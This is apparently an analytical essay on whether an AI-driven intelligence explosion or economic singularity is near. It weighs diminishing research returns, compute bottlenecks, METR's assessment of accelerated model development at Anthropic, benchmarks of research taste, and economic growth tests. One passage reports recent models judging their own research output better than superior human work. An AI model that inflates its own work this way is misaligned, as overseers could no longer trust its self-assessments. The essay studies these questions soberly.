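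### Do ideas get harder to find?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chip research shows the same pattern. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining Moore's law took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that an AI researcher would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder for any researcher to make.

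This is good evidence for diminishing returns, but an explosion requires only that the supply of researchers grow faster than the difficulty of the research. At one doubling every two years, the transistor count of a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. An eighteenfold increase in effort is a little more than four doublings, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of transistors. If the chips themselves had been able to do the research, each doubling of their transistor count might have doubled the research workforce, while the effort needed for the next doubling rose by only about 15%. Thorstad's main example of diminishing returns is therefore compatible with an explosion.

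Thorstad is right that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant, but by the same figures recalcitrance still fell. Recalcitrance is the effort per unit of improvement, and adding a million transistors to a chip took far less effort in 2014 than in 1971. With constant effort, recalcitrance would have fallen about three-millionfold over the period. Effort rose eighteenfold, so recalcitrance fell by a factor of more than 100,000 instead. Thorstad's conclusion that recalcitrance has been rising therefore depends on another objection, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

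Chips are an unusually favourable case, though. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that doubling research effort produces only about a third of a doubling in productivity. At that rate, a feedback loop would die out. Researchers have to measure whether AI software is more like chips or the rest of the economy.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad's next objection is that AI research will run into bottlenecks. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up the work done in 90 of them. If AI makes that work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days. If AI makes it a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if AI does it instantly, the project still takes ten days, so it can never run more than ten times as fast as before. Thorstad thinks some steps will probably be hard to speed up, especially in hardware, which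 requires mines, factories and a great deal of energy.

The calculation is correct, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a year's progress into about five weeks. The limit also rises if AI learns to do some of the remaining work, reaching a hundredfold when only one day of work in 100 can't be sped up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore models two processes, the growth in effective computing power from more efficient software and the shrinking share of tasks that only humans can do. The slower process limits the pace of research. In this model, AI that became more efficient every month but never learned to choose a good research question would not set off an explosion, unless other inputs could easily make up for the human contribution.

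Thorstad also argues that any way of improving AI will eventually run into a shortage of resources or a law of physics. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and engineers cannot push much more power through the same area without overheating it. New chip factories cost billions of dollars.

Physical limits mean that growth must end eventually, but not necessarily soon. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. Today's machines may therefore be far below the maximum intelligence per watt that physics permits. Software can also improve without new chips. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), growth of this kind usually slows long before it reaches infinity and follows an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for automated AI research. If it began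 only after AI had far surpassed human researchers, physical limits would not prevent the events that people call a singularity.

### Exponential computing, linear gains

Computing power has grown exponentially, but performance on many tasks has improved only linearly. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad thinks few readers will believe.

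Toby Walsh pointed out that how much a computer has improved depends partly on the scale. Players of chess and Go measure their strength in Elo points, and every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in Elo points but exponentially in its odds of winning. A linear gain in Elo is therefore weak evidence against exponential progress, although this does not justify the figure of 33 million.

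Thorstad challenged defenders of the singularity to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and wrote that nobody had yet done so. A year later METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, proposed measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long those tasks take skilled people. The time horizon had been doubling about every seven months. Cunningham and colleagues cite it as a common measure of AI capability, but note that it has flaws.

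This answers only half the challenge, because Thorstad also asked defenders to explain why growth in their chosen quantity should bring proportional growth in the ability to design AI. A model that can work for twice as long is not necessarily twice as good at research. The economists' approach avoids the problem by measuring what research effort produces, so it doesn't need a scale of intelligence.

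### One number to test

In these newer models, software improves when researchers find a way to get the same result with less computing power. Halving the computing power needed doubles software efficiency, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

Let r be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the effort anyone has ever put in, doubles once. To double efficiency again, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, there are also twice as many researchers to do it. Dividing the work by the number of researchers shows that each doubling takes

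2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 8 years | about 510 years | no finite total |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 1 year | 12 years | no finite total |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years | no finite total |
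| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.8 months | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.5 months | 1.65 years | 1.71 years |

If r is above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, as on the hyperbolic curve. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so the loop doesn't produce an explosion. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the same threshold for a fixed stock of computing power. If computing power also grows, research effort rises faster than assumed in the table.

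An early version of this argument left out diminishing returns. In 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined AIs that needed two years of their own working time to double their speed. In calendar time, the first doubling would take two years, the next one year and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, which would require r to be infinite.

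Nobody expects r to stay above 1 indefinitely, because software efficiency must have a limit. The important unknown is how many times efficiency will double before r falls below 1. Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times more efficient. They would take a little over three years if r stayed at 1.2, but 12 years if it stayed at 0.8, so a fairly small error in estimating r could change the forecast greatly.

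### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing past improvements in software with the growth in research effort. Suppose software efficiency tripled in a year, which is about 1.6 doublings, while cumulative research effort doubled. Then r is about 1.6.

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has done much of this work. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that r could well be above 1. Later that year, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. They also assumed that software can improve only up to a limit and that r falls as researchers approach it, so the acceleration eventually ends. They gave about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into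 less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

The 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which Eth and Davidson co-wrote, relies on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed the work, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. The paper also estimates that once AI matches top researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's current computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

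These central values are very uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, with ranges that include values above and below 1. Good data on both research effort and its results are scarce.

Estimates of how fast software improves also vary widely. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Earlier estimates of r assumed a threefold fall, or about 1.6 halvings a year. A tenfold fall is about 3.3 halvings, so this change alone would roughly double r and make an explosion much more likely.

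But the author then suggests that r is too high, because some inventions help more when people train larger models. One example is the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In an experiment the post describes, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at one scale of training and 26 times as efficient when both used 30 times as much computing power. Much of what looks like steady discovery may therefore come from a few inventions that became more useful as companies bought more chips. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not get those gains. The experiment used very small models, and better training data also explain part of the progress, but the author still came to think an explosion less likely.

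### Does the loop need more computing power?

AI systems that do research need computing power to test their ideas as well as to run. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as one of the strongest objections to the idea that software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion. If every promising idea needs a large experiment, a million of these systems may spend most of their time waiting for computers to become available.

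Solow and Daly disagreed over whether capital could replace natural resources. Here the question is whether research labour can replace computing power, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, again measures how easily it can. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe progress in software by

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of the software, K is the computing power available for research, L is research labour (human or AI), and θ is a constant. F combines computing power and labour into research effort. The exponent φ shows how past discoveries affect the speed of new ones, and λ allows for duplicated work when many researchers tackle the same problem.

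If σ is above 1, clever researchers can get by with fewer or smaller experiments, and an explosion happens when φ + λ is greater than 1, which is the same test as r greater than 1. If σ is below 1, extra researchers soon stop helping. For example, with σ at 0.5 and equal weights on labour and computing power, an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double the company's initial research effort. An explosion would then require φ to be above 1, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

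The estimate of σ is based on the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when wages rose and computing became much cheaper. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a 2.58% rise in research computing per employee. This puts σ at 2.58, a value at which an explosion is possible.

The second version of their model counts experiments instead of raw computing power, and assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest models. It estimates σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get more experiments. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions about an explosion, depending on how large a useful experiment has to be.

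Neither estimate is strong evidence. Both rely on only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most of those years, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. They warn that this could badly distort the second estimate, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

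Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. Researchers can sometimes predict how a large model will behave from very small ones, and AI might get better at such predictions. But an OpenAI researcher cited by Epoch AI says that many innovations look good only at small scale. A company could help settle the question by giving similar teams different amounts of computing power and comparing how much they discover.

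### Time, and the kind of intelligence that grows

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that, when AI improves in separate generations, growth reaches infinity only if the times between generations add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every generation takes at least that long, the total time is infinite, so growth cannot reach infinity, however large the gains are.

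In the table's last row, each doubling takes less than three months once a little more than a year has passed. Researchers would then have to fit several doublings into one training run, and could use the result only when the run finished. They could avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and more efficient software would shorten the runs. A minimum time between generations would rule out a mathematical singularity, but not enormous changes within a few years.

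Cunningham and colleagues compare the loop's current strength with what an explosion would need. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In their model, AI progress starts to sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate, from how much AI speeds up engineers' work, that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. By this calculation the loop is not yet strong enough, although they see ample evidence that it is getting stronger. Passing the threshold would not guarantee a lasting explosion, because the effect of each point could fall again if some other input ran short.

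Chan and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. The feedback loop depends on abilities that speed up AI research, such as writing code and choosing experiments, where a computer can often check the result within hours. Progress in other fields may depend on slower and more expensive tests, and they give biology as an example. An AI could therefore become very good at improving AI long before it became equally good at designing a battery or running a mine.

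## Are AI research and the economy speeding up?

Critics who call the singularity a myth often mean that no evidence supports it. If an intelligence explosion were beginning, AI companies would be improving their models at a rising rate. If it were also ending scarcity, national output would be growing much faster than before. Researchers have measured both, and so far only AI progress is clearly speeding up.

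### Research at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on computing power, hiring and AI use. They also saw unreleased models' scores on standard tests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

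The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores on this index rose before and after October 2025. The table shows the results, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
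| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous. Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 may exaggerate the later increase. A single jump can also look like a lasting change of pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the scores of public models alone could be explained by one jump, at the release of Claude Mythos. The unreleased models make that explanation less likely because they continue the steeper trend.

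METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher told METR that ideas used to take a day or two to implement, so people skipped some experiments they would now run. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help.

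In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it has good reason to distrust such estimates. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. In a trial METR (2026) ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer when they used AI, although they believed it had made them faster. A follow-up with newer tools gave no reliable answer because many programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI.

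Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimated the speed-up of researchers differently in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra starts from the fact that models improve through both more computing power and better software. If each used to account for half of progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2).

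Software research in turn needs both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and researchers get no extra computing power for experiments, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour, because the square root of 9 is 3. Cotra's range is four to nine times, or perhaps ten after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. This is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumed weights. If labour counted for two-thirds instead of half, tripling the pace would take only about five times as much labour.

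If Cotra's calculation is right, people who work ten times faster produce better models only twice as fast. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Even so, one doubling does not establish a runaway, which would require the pace to keep rising as the AI improves.

Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible commercial reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. The table's figures come from the evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

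### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. According to Cotra, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. Brinsa writes that the company was less certain in a private version, and that METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

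On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The announcement is therefore a forecast, although it comes from people with unusually good data. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company had already crossed the threshold. But METR compared the new pace with that of a fairly slow period, while Anthropic's policy requires comparison with the fastest sustained period, so a doubling in METR's figures may not count as one under the policy.

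### Longer tasks

METR's other main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, up from about 3.3-fold when it doubled every seven months. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

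METR needed harder tasks because the best models could already do almost all the old ones. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours when the model came out in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had so few long tasks that it could hardly distinguish a good model from a much better one.

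The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. However, the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people. METR may also have recruited better people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

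Equal steps on METR's scale differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the older progress look less impressive, but it does not explain the recent acceleration, because the best models had already passed the easy range by early 2025.

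Hyperbolic growth would shorten the doubling time, but so would a one-time switch from one exponential curve to a steeper one. METR would need to see the doubling time shrink repeatedly to distinguish between them. The tasks also come from a favourable field. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Companies can train models in these fields by automatically rewarding correct answers, so progress there may not carry over to other work.

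### Experiments and proofs

AI research also requires people to decide which experiments to run. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models do this on eight open-ended research tasks. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, ran the experiments. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing on a high-end AI chip or 120 hours by the clock. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt for comparison.

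Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, reaching their score with less than half as much computing for experiments. The confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead could be small or large. An attempt by Claude cost about a thirtieth as much as one by an average expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

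The same experiment shows no acceleration when Jaffe and Sherburn measure final scores instead of computing saved. By that measure, the models have kept to a doubling time of about 14.6 months. Diminishing returns may explain the difference. If each doubling of computing adds less to the score than the one before, equal gains in score save more and more computing. Saved computing matters more for a feedback loop that is short of chips, while the final score matters more to anyone using the result. The test also supplies the research problem, so it does not show whether AI can choose a good one.

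The most striking evidence of acceleration comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), published in early December, the LessWrong writer djbinder examines the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most often. djbinder finds that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of them in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.

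Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. AI therefore does not seem to succeed mainly by searching for counterexamples, which could require more persistence than insight. Mathematics is still an unusually good field for AI, because a proof needs no laboratory and software can check it line by line.

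### Work that is hard to check

METR's tests show that AI models are weak at tasks that can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

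AI models are also weaker at judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Across 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. A human researcher would agree with them about 77% of the time, and random guessing would give 50%.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models found the right broad directions but were far worse at predicting particular approaches. Both tests score proposals on agreement with people, so an excellent idea that no human had thought of would score badly.

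Epoch AI avoided part of this problem by using tasks from its own work and grading the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it reports that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, though, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would be a serious fault in a system meant to improve itself without supervision.

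OpenAI's results have also been uneven. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It warned that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as the amount of code or the number of experiments. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the company reported in November that its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved checking a training run, but failed at 75% of the complex programming tasks for the software that runs the models.

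The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures discredit the forecasts based on METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates of how long a task can be for AI to succeed 80% of the time. Extrapolating from test scores gives 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam's estimates from the companies' own data are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter.

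The size of the gap depends on the 80% standard. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, so a 50% standard would give a horizon of roughly that length, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Some requests inside a company may also be impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. Still, a tenfold gap between tests and ordinary work is large enough that we can't assume the two improve at the same pace.

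The first of the four claims therefore has some evidence behind it, contrary to the charge that the singularity has none. AI is progressing fast, and at an increasing rate, in research that people or computers can easily check, and AI itself is probably one of the causes. The evidence is much weaker for research that depends on judgement.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus asked how national statistics would look if a singularity were coming. He defined a singularity as a point after which growth accelerates sharply because improvements in computing and AI spread through the whole economy. He considered two ways this could happen.

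Economic growth could speed up if people respond to cheaper digital goods by spending a larger share of their income on them. The fastest-improving part of the economy would then become the largest, which would raise the average rate of growth.

The other depends on how easily firms can replace workers with computers and other capital. The production function from the 1974 models applies here too, with labour in place of the natural resource. Suppose capital initially earns 30% of all income, and capital per worker then rises a hundredfold. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, capital's share rises to 81%. If the elasticity is 0.5, the share falls to 0.4%, because additional machines are of little use without more workers. When the elasticity is 2, output comes to depend almost entirely on capital. Since output also pays for new capital, growth can then continue without more workers.

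Nordhaus tested both possibilities, mostly on American data. These were his main tests.

| What an approaching singularity should produce | Did it appear? |
|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards the goods whose prices fall fastest | no |
| Productivity growth speeds up | no |
| Capital earns a rising share of income | yes |
| Capital grows faster and faster compared with output | no |
| Computers and software become a larger share of all capital | yes |
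| Wages grow faster and faster | no |

Rising wages are a sign of automation in this model because each worker has more and more capital to work with and so produces more. Nordhaus extrapolated the two trends that passed his tests and found that they would not bring a singularity until around 2100 or later, so he concluded that it was not near.

His tests remain useful because he set out in advance what a believer should expect to see. But his data predate ChatGPT, and extrapolation cannot predict a technology that suddenly makes workers much easier to replace. Capital's share of income may also have risen for reasons unrelated to computers, such as weaker competition between firms.

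### The cost disease

Most of the tests failed for a reason that William Baumol described in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes four musicians as long today as it did in Mozart's time, while a factory worker now produces far more per hour. Concert halls still have to pay wages that compete with other jobs, so tickets become more expensive compared with factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it also affects teaching, nursing and other work in which productivity rises slowly.

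The cost disease can also slow the growth of the whole economy. Suppose people spend half their income on factory goods and half on care, productivity rises only in the factories, and a fixed number of workers can move between the two sectors. The table shows how far total output rises, depending on how readily people switch from care to factory goods.

| Factory productivity | Fixed proportions (elasticity 0) | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
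|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times higher | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 100 times higher | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |
| unlimited | 2 | no limit | no limit |

If people want factory goods and care in fixed proportions, even factories that need no workers can only double total output. By the time factories are 100 times as productive, 99% of workers provide care, so further improvements in the factories barely raise output. Farming changed in a similar way, employing about 40% of American workers in 1900 and less than 2% now, partly because demand for food grew more slowly than farm productivity.

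Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They divide the economy into many tasks, each done by either people or machines, and assume that one task is a poor substitute for another. Machines gradually take over more of the tasks, and growth is limited by the work that is "essential and yet hard to improve".

In one version, machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year. With an elasticity σ between tasks, income per person grows in the long run at a rate of

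θ/(1 − σ)

If σ is 0.5 and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, growth is 2% a year. It stays at 2% even when machines do nearly everything, because the remaining tasks become more valuable and people move into them. This may explain why more than a century of automation did not make growth accelerate.

The formula allows for explosive growth. If machines took over 10% of the remaining tasks each year, growth would be 20%. If they could do every task, labour would no longer limit output, and growth could keep rising as the machines improved. The cost disease is therefore a strong argument against expecting explosive growth from AI that only writes software and proves theorems. The argument is much weaker for AI combined with robots that can also nurse, teach and build, unless people insist on having a human do the work.

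### When computing gets cheaper

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, made a related objection in 2005 and reposted it in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*. Cheaper computing adds to growth roughly in proportion to how much people spend on it. If computing makes up 4% of all spending and becomes 25% more productive every year, it adds about one percentage point to annual growth (4% of 25%). If people spend less on computing as prices fall, and its share drops to 1%, the same technical progress adds only a quarter of a point. By the time computing is almost free, it could add almost nothing to growth.

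This argument is a good answer to anyone who treats a chart of falling computing costs as a forecast of economic growth. But it depends on spending falling, and spending on AI has risen steeply. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. For now, as AI gets cheaper, people buy so much more of it that their total spending rises.

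Even this acceleration may not mean that any company is growing faster than before. Todd points out that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total. Suppose one company has revenue of 9 and triples it every year, while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue goes from 10 to 37, 181 and 1,243, which is growth of 3.7-fold, 4.9-fold and 6.9-fold, although neither company has accelerated.

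Eightfold annual growth cannot last long in an ordinary economy. An industry that started at 0.5% of the economy would match the rest in about two and a half years if the rest stood still. Either the industry's growth will slow, perhaps for Quiggin's reason, or total output will begin to rise much faster. Such rapid growth also means that a small effect on the economy today is only weak evidence of what will happen in a few years.

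### Growth and jobs in 2025 and 2026

Economists who study AI often call growth of 30% a year or more "explosive". At 30%, output doubles in 2.6 years. In January 2026, before the war in the Middle East, the International Monetary Fund estimated that the world economy had grown 3.3% in 2025 and forecast the same for 2026. At that rate, output takes more than 21 years to double.

The economy of the United States, where the largest AI companies are based, grew by about 2% in 2025, more slowly than in 2024. Output per hour worked rose by between 2 and 3%, faster than in most years since the mid-2000s but no faster than during the computer boom of 1995 to 2004. One good year does not establish a trend, and explosive growth in output has not yet appeared.

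AI has affected growth mainly through spending on construction and equipment. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of American output in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. The net effect was smaller because companies import many of the chips, and because cheaper borrowing and electricity might have helped other industries grow without the boom. This investment makes computers and software a larger part of all capital, so it strengthens the result of one of the two tests already passed. The investment does not yet show that the equipment makes the rest of the economy more productive.

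AI has not caused mass unemployment either. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) puts American unemployment at 4.0%, which is low by historical standards, although hiring has stalled. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with well over a million total US layoffs in a typical month. Companies may not always give the real reason for layoffs, and the count excludes people they did not hire because of AI. Goldman also estimates that data-centre projects have raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend.

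Slow growth now does not prove that AI's effect on the economy will stay small. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, after companies had spent years reorganizing their work around computers. It then ran at about 3% a year for a decade, roughly twice the earlier rate. AI could repeat that pattern, perhaps with a shorter delay. That would be one of the best decades for productivity in modern times, but growth of 30% a year would be ten times as fast.

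## How have past forecasts turned out?

Explosive growth has not appeared in the statistics, so people who expect it rely on forecasts. Forecasters have been predicting dates for intelligent machines and runaway growth for about 70 years, and many of those dates have passed. Forecasts by believers and sceptics can be checked in the same way, by comparing what they expected, and by when, with what happened.

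### Infinite population, due in November 2026

The most famous forecast of a mathematical singularity was about people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published an article in *Science* that put the date at Friday, 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found a formula that fitted them with a typical error of about 7%:

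N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. N grows hyperbolically, going to infinity as t approaches 2026.87, in mid-November 2026.

The formula came with a causal explanation. In many species, crowding slows growth because the animals compete for food. But people can communicate and work together, so von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that a larger population would overcome natural hazards better and grow faster. An intelligence explosion would work in much the same way, with machines in place of people.

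The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For more than 30 years, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But the growth rate had peaked at 2.3% a year in 1963, according to Our World in Data, and is now 0.9%. For the formula to hold, the rate had to keep rising, to 3% in 1994 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth fell below the required rate in the mid-1970s, but the total didn't fall behind until about 20 years later, so anyone who watched only the total would have noticed the failure late.

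The world population was around 8.3 billion on November 13, 2026, according to UN data cited in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The birth rate is roughly half what it was in 1960 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*) that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

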